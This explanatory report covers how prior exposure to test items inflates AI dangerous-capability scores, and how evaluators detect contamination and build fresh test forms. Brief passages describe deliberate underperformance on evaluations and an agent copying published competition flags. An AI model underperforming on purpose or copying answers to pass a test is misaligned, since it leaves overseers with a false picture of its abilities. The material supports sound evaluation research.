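Attackers can use a software flaw long after its disclosure because many people are slow to install the patch that fixes it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. A model that remembers a published attack can help someone break into machines that still lack the patch, so recall is a real capability here. Remembering an attack is not evidence that the model can find a flaw nobody has reported.

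Anthropic has tested an ability between reciting a known attack and discovering a new flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave models the patches for 21 Windows flaws and asked them to build working attacks. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested, so the models couldn't have been reciting attacks they had read in training. They also had no network access. But they didn't have to discover the flaws, because comparing the software before and after a patch shows where the flaw was. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, built eight working attacks for about $2,000 each, and no other model built any.

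| What the model does | What a pass shows | How prior exposure affects a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a published attack | It can help attack unpatched systems | Recall is what the test measures |
| Builds an attack from a patch | It can exploit a flaw soon after disclosure | The model may recall an attack instead of building one |
| Finds an unreported flaw | It can discover flaws | Once someone publishes the flaw, the model may recall it |

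If Anthropic reran the Windows test in two years on a model trained on public accounts of those flaws, a pass might show only recall, which is a lesser ability than the original test measured.

Evaluators can test discovery repeatedly by using flaws that they know about and the model doesn't. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 attacks on smart contracts, all reported after the tested models' cutoffs. The models had to find the flaws themselves, and Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts. BlockSec's agents had exploited none of 22 recently attacked contracts, so the outcome may depend heavily on the model, the tasks and the set-up.

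Finding flaws that nobody had reported is stronger evidence still, because there was no answer for the model to memorise. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed, after human review, 5,087 flaws found with Claude models in 680 open-source projects. But a count of discoveries isn't a success rate, so it can't show on its own how much one version has improved on another.

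### Why a failure can be easier to interpret than a pass

If exposure to the test can only raise a model's score, the score is an upper limit on its unaided pass rate. Suppose a developer has committed to act at a pass rate of 40%. An exposed model that scores 20% would pass at most 20% unaided, apart from random error, so it is below the threshold. An exposed model that scores 44% might be below it unaided, and the evaluator needs a fresh test to find out.

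The same holds for a single pass or fail, with one surprise. Suppose a capable model passes a test 90% of the time, an incapable one passes 5% of the time, and the evaluator initially considers the two equally likely. Now suppose the model has seen the test, and recall turns half of its would-be failures into passes.

| Result | Chance the model is capable, if it hasn't seen the test | Chance the model is capable, if it has |
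|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95% | 64% |
| Fail | 10% | 10% |

Exposure to the test makes a pass much weaker evidence of capability but does not change how strongly a failure suggests incapability. Recall halves the chance of failing for capable and incapable models alike, so the ratio between those chances stays the same. A failure after exposure would be stronger evidence of incapability only if recall helped capable models more, which is plausible when they can combine a half-remembered solution with their own skill.

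A failure is also less reassuring when the model was already likely to be capable. If the evaluator had put the chance that the model is capable at 80% instead of 50% before the test, a failure would lower it to 30%. Borsboom and colleagues prove a general version of this. When one group is more able on average and abilities are equally spread in both, passes are more trustworthy and failures less trustworthy in the more able group, even if the test satisfies measurement invariance. Each generation of models tends to be more able than the last, so the same failing score becomes less reassuring with each generation.

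All of this assumes that exposure never lowers a score. If the model has learned to refuse half the time on this test, and recall plays no part, the chance that it is capable despite failing is 36% instead of 10%. Refusals are rare on some tests, though. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused only 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions, so explicit refusals could have lowered its score only slightly.

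If a model's score recovers after very little retraining, the model probably had the knowledge all along. O'Brien and colleagues report that most earlier methods for suppressing dangerous abilities fail within several hundred steps of further training, whereas their models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps.

Sandbagging is worse for the evaluator because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one, as OpenAI found when it instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform. If a capable model would always fail on purpose, a failure leaves the evaluator's estimate at 51%, almost where it started.

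A model may also fail because the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time. Cheng and colleagues report results from ExploitBench, which asks models to attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of that software for 21 of them. Only one other model did so, for two flaws, and it needed its own proprietary supporting software. With the standard supporting software, it would have looked incapable. So a failure rules out a capability only for set-ups no better than the one tested. An evaluator who wants more reassurance should switch off the model's safeguards, as Xiao and colleagues did for Anthropic's public models, and give it the tools that a serious attacker would have.

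### Dismissing a high score, and reading too much into one

A developer whose model scores 55% when the threshold is 40% has an obvious reason to blame contamination. For contamination to lift a model from 40% to 55%, recall would have to produce correct answers to a quarter of the items the model would otherwise fail (0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25). If recall works on half of the seen items that the model would otherwise fail, half the test must have leaked, and finding a few of the questions on a website is far from enough to show that.

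Better evidence would be a score below the threshold on unseen items of the same difficulty, or on the leaked items after removing whatever revealed the answers. Anthropic removed the leaks for BrowseComp, and Opus 4.6 still answered most of the affected questions correctly. If the items test hazardous facts, a high score is concerning even when the test was contaminated, because users can get those facts from the model however it learned them.

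The content of an answer can also show whether the model went beyond what it might have read. One ExploitBench flaw, from 2023, already had public attacks that worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. One of the benchmark's creators said he had privately discussed the same approach with the author of a public attack, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview may well have read about the flaw, but it probably didn't copy this solution. This is a single case, which researchers picked out because it was impressive, so it is weak evidence of how often the model can do this.

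Passing a dangerous-capability test does not by itself show that a model is a threat. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. Jin and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice score is also an upper limit on what a model can recall without seeing the options. In their study of twelve models, hazardous knowledge, resistance to pressure and the usability of answers were only weakly to moderately correlated, at 0.33 to 0.56. The small sample makes those figures imprecise, but they give no reason to infer one of these properties from another.

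Partial successes in cyber tests can lead to the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed Windows through 15 of the 21 flaws but didn't turn any of them into a working attack. Even a working attack is only part of a real campaign, in which someone also has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. To show that a remembered solution amounts to a threat, the critic would need evidence that the model can use it to complete an attack on a real or realistic target, and that it gives the attacker something a web search would not.

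A developer who wrongly dismisses a high score may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, whereas wrongly accepting the score restricts a model that could have been more widely useful. Until a fresh test is ready, it is safer to treat the threshold as possibly crossed, as OpenAI did with Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level.

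## How to tell whether a model has seen a test

A developer that suspects its model has seen a test can search the training data for it. An outside evaluator usually can't, so it has to look for signs of exposure in the model itself. With some models, the evaluator can see the probability assigned to each token of a text, but with others it can see only the answers. Which methods the evaluator can use depends on this access, and every method misses some kinds of exposure.

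### Searching the training data

The standard method is an overlap search, in which the developer searches the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) from the test items. Anthropic, for example, searched Claude Opus 4.5's training data for 20-token sequences. The developer can delete the matching documents before training, or use them afterwards to estimate what share of the test the model has seen.

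*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes such a search for a family of open models. The developers searched all their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. Rare phrases counted for more than common ones, and short items had to match more closely than long ones. The fine-tuning data for reasoning had the highest match rate, at 0.026% of documents. One document can contain a whole test, so even at this rate a model could have seen a large share of the items.

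Overlap searches also raise false alarms. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks as training material, flagged any book that shared a run of 13 words (a 13-gram) with a test. A book can share such a run without containing a test item, so the paper treats its counts as upper limits on word-for-word leaks. It also notes that the search can't rule out paraphrased leaks.

Anthropic's filter can miss an item if a few words are changed, and a full paraphrase may leave nothing to match. "A train leaves Leeds at nine and reaches York forty minutes later" and "A train that departs Leeds at nine arrives in York after forty minutes" give the same information, but the longest run of words they share is "Leeds at nine", so an 8-gram search finds no match.

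*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test items can also escape a simple overlap search and still inflate scores. Its developers therefore searched the English documents before translating them. This search doesn't catch translations that other people have already posted on the web.

Few developers report searching by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed disclosures by the developers of leading models and found that every method the developers named matched text, using n-grams of 10 to 20. Only the documentation for Gemini 2.5 mentioned matching by meaning, and it gave no details.

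*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for test items in the training data of a cybersecurity model, which combined an 8-gram search with a search of embeddings. The embedding search looked for training texts whose cosine similarity to a test item was between 0.75 and 0.95, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. It ignored anything above 0.95 because exact matching should already have caught it. But a copy with one word changed could score above 0.95 without being an exact match, and then only the 8-gram search would find it. Someone also has to decide how similar is too similar, since two different questions about the same software flaw may have very similar embeddings.

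### Membership tests

Training a model on a text usually raises the probability the model assigns to it. In a membership test, the evaluator measures these probabilities for the test items and for similar items that the model can't have seen. If the probabilities are clearly higher for the test items, the model has probably seen them. One item is poor evidence, because a simple sentence is probable whether or not it was in the training data. Newer methods therefore combine hundreds of items.

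The result then depends on the items used for comparison. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that handle this differently. LLM Dataset Inference uses real items that the model has not seen, while Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses items written by another model. CoDeC needs no comparison items and instead places another item from the same test before each item, then checks whether the model's confidence rises or falls. The added item usually helps with unfamiliar material but does little for a model that has already learned the test.

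The researchers first tried the methods on four Pythia models, whose training data are public. For each model, every method had to judge seen and unseen text from four sources, making 32 verdicts per method.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 | Missed the seen text from one source |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 | Missed all the seen text and flagged some unseen text |
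| CoDeC | 16 | Flagged everything |

Random guessing would get 16 right on average. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference improved to 23 when its comparison texts came from a model trained on far more data, but a single benchmark doesn't contain that much text.

Even the best method, LLM Dataset Inference, did worse under more realistic conditions. It flagged all three OLMo 2 models it was tested on as having trained on the practice questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, although their developers had not trained them on either. The method had used the official test questions as the unseen comparison, and these may have differed from the practice questions in difficulty or style. Across all 335 trials, on 25 models, it was correct in only 201 (60%).

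A membership test can also fail because the benchmark is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of exposed items that such a test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (d·√n)

Here n is the number of items, and d is the gap between the average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen-item scores. The formula is set for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

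| Items in the test | Smallest detectable share if d = 1 | If d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 50% |
| 500 | 11% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 11% |

Many dangerous-capability evaluations have fewer than 100 items. With 100 items, 20 of them leaked, and a d of 0.5, the membership test would miss the leak about three times in four. This estimate is optimistic. Shihab and colleagues checked the formula behind it in nine settings that met their validity conditions, and it always underestimated the number of items needed, typically giving about 60% of that number.

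The value of d, the standardised gap between seen and unseen questions, depends on what the model saw. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 reading questions, in different forms. The gap was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. They detected no gap when the model saw answers without questions, so this kind of test may well miss a leak of only the answer key.

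Later training can also hide the evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked answers to half the questions in six benchmarks. The model scored about 9 points higher than a copy fine-tuned only on clean data. Given one seen and one unseen question, several detectors picked out the seen one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

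Wang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on clean problems, and the detectors generally performed worse afterward. But the contaminated model kept much of its advantage, scoring 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a clean model that had gone through the same stages.

When the researchers instead contaminated a finished reasoning model in its last stage of training, most detectors did little better than chance. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, as Olmo 3 had improved on unseen MuSR mysteries, so its confidence differed little between seen and unseen questions.

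### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect contamination without unseen comparison items. A published test is usually a file with its items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model trained on the file may, because it has learned which item follows which.

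The evaluator joins the items into one long text in the published order and records the probability that the model assigns to it. The evaluator then shuffles the items m times, records the probability of each shuffled version and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

A small p is evidence that the model has seen the file, because p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time if it hadn't. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/100, or 0.01, when the published order scores higher than every shuffle. If four shuffles score higher than the published order, p is 0.05. A p of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, and the model would have to process the whole test for each one.

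To avoid this computation, Oren and colleagues also divide the test into blocks of neighbouring items. For each block, they compare the probability the model gives the published order with the average for shuffled orders. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the published order is consistently more probable. This version has no fixed lower limit on p.

Both versions of the order test were checked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. Both versions detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reasonably reliable at about four. In the Hubble experiments, even one copy could raise a score, so the order test can miss exposure that affects results.

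Oren and colleagues also tested four public models on eight benchmarks, along with a medical model that had certainly not seen them. The strongest positive result was for Mistral-7B on a science exam, with a p-value of 0.001. But they ran 38 tests, and about two would fall below 0.05 by chance. Correcting for this lowers the cut-off to about 0.0013, so they rightly treated the result as borderline.

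The order test's false-alarm rate is reliable only if the published order is arbitrary. If a test's designers number the items or sort them by topic, even a model that has never seen the test may assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. Designers can prevent this by shuffling the items before they release the file and saying that they did.

The order test also requires the model to have seen the items together and in their published order, so it will miss paraphrases and questions scattered across websites. The sets that Oren and colleagues inserted had 500 to 1,533 items, so the test is better suited to a long multiple-choice exam than to a cyber evaluation with a few dozen tasks. Zarzecki and colleagues didn't include the order test in their trials, so their 60% success rate doesn't apply to it.

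### Trying to recover the answers

When a model returns only text, the evaluator can try to get it to recite the test. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. The original fix is public, so a model may have read it during training.

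The first signs that models had seen the test came from faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that required a function name the description never mentioned. A model should almost never pass a task like that on skill alone, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

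In one of them, the hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only` in Django, a toolkit for building websites, but the description did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting and the approximate version of Django that introduced it. This information seems to have come from Django's release notes, so the model may have learned about the change without seeing the benchmark. If recall explained all 31 successes, it would account for about 6 points of the model's score. The best published score had risen by the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

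OpenAI then automated the search for memorised answers. For every task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the hidden tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each answer. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply, which can make that model more likely to continue from memory. One grading model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, a second grading model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

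OpenAI recovered word-for-word material from all three models, but the published examples are not equally convincing.

| Model | What GPT-5 gave it | What it produced | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task number and part of the description | The two lines that the fix added, placed a few lines too early | The description already suggests much of the fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task number and the topic | The code and comment that the fix deleted | Older public copies of the program contain the same code |
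| Gemini 3 Flash | The task number | The replacement code, with its line numbers | The model may have seen the fix on the project's own site |

The Gemini example is the strongest because the prompt revealed so little. Even so, the model may have learned the fix from the project rather than from the benchmark. The source doesn't affect whether the score is inflated, because the model had seen the answer either way, but it matters for finding out how the test leaked.

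The audit is good evidence that each model had memorised some of the material. It is much weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published selected examples but no rate for each model. OpenAI also ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, which it recommends as a replacement, and found rarer and milder cases. This suggests that the procedure doesn't flag contamination indiscriminately.

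Probing puts a private test at the same risk as grading with a hosted model, because the evaluator has to give the answers to the model that writes the questions. Those questions may also reveal parts of the answers to the model being probed.

### Altered items and copied solutions

Another approach that needs only the model's answers is to change the questions and see whether the score falls. A model that has memorised an answer will tend to repeat it when the question changes. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used this method on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A search of the training data had found the text of most of the questions together with their answers.

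Anthropic rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, it asked for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memorisation had probably not raised Mythos Preview's score by much, even though most of the questions had leaked.

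That is a reasonable conclusion, but the comparison can't rule out a modest effect. At a score of 86%, the difference between two independent sets of 100 items has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, although using the same charts in both sets probably narrows it. The altered items may also have been slightly easier, which would explain why all three models did better on them and could hide a few points of inflation. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the gap found in a clean model, but no such model was available here because all three may have seen the originals. Altering the questions also can't show whether a model already knows the charts from the original papers.

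Some tests are hard to alter. Anthropic found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, in its training data, but it could make equivalent versions of only a few questions. So it left the score out of the system card.

Evaluators can also look for copying in the model's solutions. For three versions of SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. The Claude model treated identical comments as evidence of memorisation, but not code that any competent programmer would have written. A separate check looked for copied comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any of the tested models, Anthropic marked the whole problem as suspect.

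No cut-off probability is obviously right, so Anthropic recalculated the scores at every cut-off from 0 to 1. At 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each version. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, originally at least 9.5 points, shrank by at most 3.5 points, so at least 6 points remained. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every cut-off, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems were left. Anthropic also cites similar gains on private benchmarks, which is stronger evidence because those problems were not in any training data.

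The analysis found signs of memorisation. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions of the original fix. When Anthropic put the suspect problems back, the older models' pass rates fell, which suggests that these problems were harder than average. But Mythos Preview's pass rate hardly changed. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have memorised some of the harder problems.

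The analysis is better evidence that Mythos Preview surpasses its predecessor in capability than of what it would score without remembered solutions. Removing hard problems makes the test easier, as in the MMLU simulation, so the score on the remaining problems may still be too high to compare with a capability threshold. The grading model could also fail to flag a solution that Mythos Preview remembered but reworded.

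### What a negative result is worth

An evaluator who finds no sign of exposure still has to ask how likely the method was to find it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has seen a test. A probe catches 60% of exposures and gives a false alarm for 2% of clean models. These numbers are invented. If the probe finds nothing,

chance of exposure = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.12 / 0.806 ≈ 15%

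The negative result halves the chance that the model has seen the test, but about one in seven models with this result will still have seen it. A positive result is much more informative.

| Exposures that the probe catches | Chance of exposure after a negative | Chance of exposure after a positive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 81% |
| 60% | 15% | 93% |
| 90% | 4% | 95% |

For a negative result to leave less than a 5% chance that the model has seen the test, the probe would have to catch about 88% of exposures. Running a probe that catches 60% twice would lower the chance to about 7%, but only if the two runs failed for unrelated reasons. If the model saw a translation and the probe looks for English text, a second run will probably miss it too. Combining methods with different weaknesses, such as an overlap search and a set of altered items, makes more sense.

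The detection rate in this calculation is usually unknown. A developer can estimate it by training a copy of the model on some of the items and checking whether the method detects them. The estimate applies only to the kind of exposure the developer tried, so a method that detects exact copies may still miss paraphrases.

Shihab and colleagues also devised a calculation that gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of items a model has seen. With 512 items, it returned zero in every setting, even when they had included items the model had seen. It would have needed at least 3,500 items to confirm that 10% to 20% of a test had leaked. A zero is therefore almost no evidence that the model hasn't seen any of the test, though a minimum above zero would be trustworthy.

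### Options for an outside evaluator

An outsider who can only send prompts to a closed model can probe it for answers, compare its results on original and altered items, check its solutions for copying, and ask it to reproduce a canary string. Membership and order tests become possible if the company provides token probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, but some interfaces may give them only for the model's own output. Shihab and colleagues add that outsiders generally lack matched sets of seen and unseen items for a closed model, so they can't measure how often a membership test would miss exposure.

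Only the developer can run the overlap search, but an outsider can ask for one. If the test is secret, the evaluator could send hashes of its n-grams (short codes calculated from the text) instead of the questions. The developer would hash its training data the same way and report any matches. *K2-Horizon*'s developers use hashed n-grams to speed up their search. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to search all the data and report everything it found. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data remain the most reliable basis for claims that a test is clean, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

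Altered versions of the test items are usually the best first check in a dangerous-capability evaluation of a closed model. They directly measure how much having seen the test affects the score, and using them doesn't require the company's cooperation or reveal the original answers. If the model does much worse on the altered items than on the originals, and the two sets are equally hard, the lower score is the better estimate of what it can do.

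## Repeating the measurement with new test items

When a model has probably seen a test, the evaluator can give it questions it can't have seen, much as examiners give people an alternate form of an exam. Both have to find out whether the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

### Where unseen items come from

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways information about an answer can reach a model. The training data may contain the item itself, the source it was based on, a later report of the outcome it concerns, or many problems built on the same pattern. The model may also find the answer during the test. Keeping the items private prevents only the first. For example, a private set of questions based on published medical cases gives little protection if the model was trained on the case reports.

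| Source of new items | What it prevents | What could still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written after the training cutoff | Training on the tasks | Practice on similar tasks, or solutions that people post before the run |
| Generated variants of old tasks | Reciting the original text | Memory of the method, if the variants keep it |
| Proprietary data | Copying from public sources | Publications with similar results, or the owner's use of the data in training |
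| A sealed reserve | Contact with the items before their first use | Practice on similar tasks, or a leak after the first use |

Organisers hold hundreds of hacking competitions a year, which provide a steady supply of new cyber tasks. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on five live competitions in 2025, using two agent harnesses. On average, the models solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of 180 older ones from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection covering 2017 to 2023.

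Evaluators can also leave web search on when they use unreleased challenges from a live competition, because there are usually no published answers to copy. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one of the agents on the old collection, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Its logs contained 71 attempts to use published answers, and in 63 of them the agent simply copied the flag, the hidden text that proves a solution.

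Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference between 6.3% and 14.4% comes from exposure to the old challenges and how much from difficulty. Ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks these competitions, suggest that the old and new challenges are about equally hard, but a rating for a whole competition is a poor guide to the difficulty of its individual tasks. The team also could not repeat the live runs often enough to calculate reliable error margins. Old tasks don't always inflate scores by much. *CyberGym* (2025), which tests models on a large set of tasks based on real software flaws, reports that contamination had only a limited effect, even though the tasks may overlap with the models' training data.

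### Variants made by a program

A program can turn one old task into many new ones. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make 23 altered versions of each of 16 hacking challenges written in Python. The program can rename everything in the code, insert useless loops, conditions, functions and comments, or scramble the code with an obfuscator. The flaw stays the same, and the program confirms that the original solution still works. Nine models in 13 configurations then attempted every version five times.

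| Version of the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| Useless code and comments of all four kinds | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all four kinds | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% |

The models didn't need to recognise the names to solve the challenges. But a model that remembers how to solve a challenge can still solve it when the variables have new names, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation. The researchers had also picked challenges that leading models solved reliably, so earlier exposure to them could not raise the scores much.

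The low scores in the last three rows also do not show that the models had memorised the originals, because the altered versions took more work. In 97.9% of failures, the model ran out of its 200,000-token budget. With all four kinds of useless material in the code, the models made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals. An evaluator who used the altered versions as a replacement test would therefore underestimate what the models could do on the original.

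Even a small change in the information a model receives can decide the result. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a program that generates simulated attack scenarios for the security company Scantist. On one scenario, three models failed all 18 attempts. When Wan put a list of the installed software modules in a directory the models could read, they succeeded in all 18. A generator that accidentally hides or reveals such a detail can therefore produce two supposedly equivalent tasks with pass rates of 0% and 100%.

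Each variant also needs to be checked. Wan's collection has 1,387 versions of 81 scenarios, but he reran the validation checks on only 359 of those versions. He counts a change of industry, such as from a bank to a hospital, as a new surface rather than a new kind of attack. He calls randomising the surface "a mitigation, not proof of contamination resistance".

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured how much of the accuracy gain from leaked questions remains after the questions are reworded. They fine-tuned four models on the public wording of a hundred mathematics questions. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing the leaked wording with the rewordings would have shown a difference of only 6 points and missed about three quarters of the 25-point gain. The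 95% interval for the missed share is wide, from 50% to 113%.

*LeakScale* (2026) supports this with a different design. It trained matched copies of models on opposite halves of a benchmark, so that each half served as the unseen comparison for the other. Exposure still gave an advantage in all eight tests that changed the surface or structure of the tasks. Both studies added the leaked items late in training, when exposure has a strong effect, so the figures may not hold for a test that appeared once in a model's early web text. But they weaken the evidence from altered items, because a small drop in score could mean that the model has memorised the answers and can still produce them when the questions are reworded.

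Changing the correct answer, as Anthropic did with its chart questions, prevents a model from passing by recalling the answer, but the model could still use a method it remembers. To rule that out, the evaluator needs tasks that require a different method.

### Private data and sealed reserves

Biology evaluations already rely heavily on private items. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can connect a change in a real laboratory procedure with its effect on the result. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research, scored 63.2%, and GPT-5.5, the general model it is based on, scored 55.8%. Distinguishing this difference from chance would take about 340 independent questions.

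OpenAI calls the data "proprietary and thus uncontaminated", but proprietary data can still be contaminated. Although the data are unlikely to be on the web, published experiments may have had the same outcome, and only OpenAI can confirm that it kept the data out of training. OpenAI had also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on extra life-science material, so some of the gain could come from practice on this type of question. OpenAI uses Labwork Bench to measure how useful the model is to scientists, not how dangerous it is.

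OpenAI uses other private test sets for the dangerous capabilities. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, and if one came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. These rules reduce the risk that the model has read the source, which keeping the test private would not do by itself. OpenAI also uses unpublished questions made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and unpublished virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical test except the virology questions, and OpenAI treated it as having High capability in the biological and chemical domain.

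SecureBio's own agent tests suggest how much published methods can help. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could design DNA fragments, program a laboratory robot, and disguise DNA sequences from DNA suppliers' screening. Some models scored 100% on the first two tasks, which draw on well-documented methods. The models did worst on the third, which has no published procedure. That task may simply be harder, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models relied on what they had read. Three models refused the third task every time, so a replacement task would also have to provoke refusals about as often.

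A sealed reserve is a set of items that the designers write along with the original test and then hold back. If they choose the reserve at random, the two sets should differ in difficulty only by chance, and nobody has to recreate the original writing process years later. The coding test SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 problems, but according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the designers divided them by software project into a public set (11 projects), a held-out set (12) and a commercial set (18). Some projects may be harder to work on than others, so a model's scores on the three sets are not directly comparable.

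### Using an older model to compare two forms

When the forms differ in difficulty, evaluators can measure the difference using a reference model, an older stored checkpoint known not to have seen either form. Suppose form A is the old test and form B the new one, and the two models have the following invented scores.

| Model | Form A | Form B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, which has seen neither form | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
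| New model, which may have seen form A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The old model's scores suggest that form B is 5 points harder. The new model's gap is larger than that by

(70 − 50) − (40 − 35) = 15 points

which is the estimated effect of exposure. Without it, the new model would have scored about 55% on form A. If the developer had committed to act at 60%, the model would cross that threshold with its raw score but not with the corrected one. Both models need the same harness on both forms.

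Percentage points aren't always a fair unit, since a model at 95% has less room to improve than one at 50%. Test designers therefore often convert a pass rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The old model's log-odds are −0.41 on form A and −0.62 on form B, a difference of 0.21. Adding this difference to the new model's log-odds of 0 on form B gives an expected value of 0.21 on form A, or a pass rate of 55.3%. The estimated effect of exposure is then 14.7 points, almost the same as before.

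All four scores have random error. With 100 items per form, and treating the scores as independent,

standard error = √( (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 100 ) ≈ 9.6 points

The 95% margin is about 19 points either way, so an estimate of 15 points is inconclusive because the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 34 points. With about 160 items per form, the margin would shrink to 15 points. Even then, a true effect of 15 points would reach significance only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 320 items per form. With 10 items per form, the margin is 60 points, which is too wide for the comparison to be useful.

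These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the scores aren't independent. Both models take the same items and tend to fail the same hard ones, and that part of the error cancels out. If the two models' results on each item had a correlation of 0.4, the standard error with 100 items would be about 7.5 points and the margin just under 15. An evaluator with the item-by-item results can calculate the correlation instead of guessing it.

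### How the comparison can fail

The calculation assumes that, without exposure, the difference in difficulty would be the same for both models. Scores from an old model that fails almost every item can't show whether this is true. Suppose the old model had scored 2% on form A and 1% on form B. In percentage points, the excess gap would be (70 − 50) − (2 − 1) = 19. On the log-odds scale, however, form A is enough easier that the new model should score 67% on it without exposure, which leaves an effect of only 3 points. When the two scales disagree this much, the old model is too weak to serve as a reference.

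The assumption also fails if the forms test different mixtures of skills. If form A has more attacks on websites and form B more attacks on hardware, a new model that improved mainly at attacking websites will show an excess gap without having seen either form. Broken items can have a similar effect. Suppose the old model would pass 40% of any sound test and the new one 70%, but 30% of the items on form B contain mistakes that make them impossible to pass. The scores on form B drop to 28% and 49%, and the excess gap is (70 − 49) − (40 − 28) = 9 points, although neither model has seen either form.

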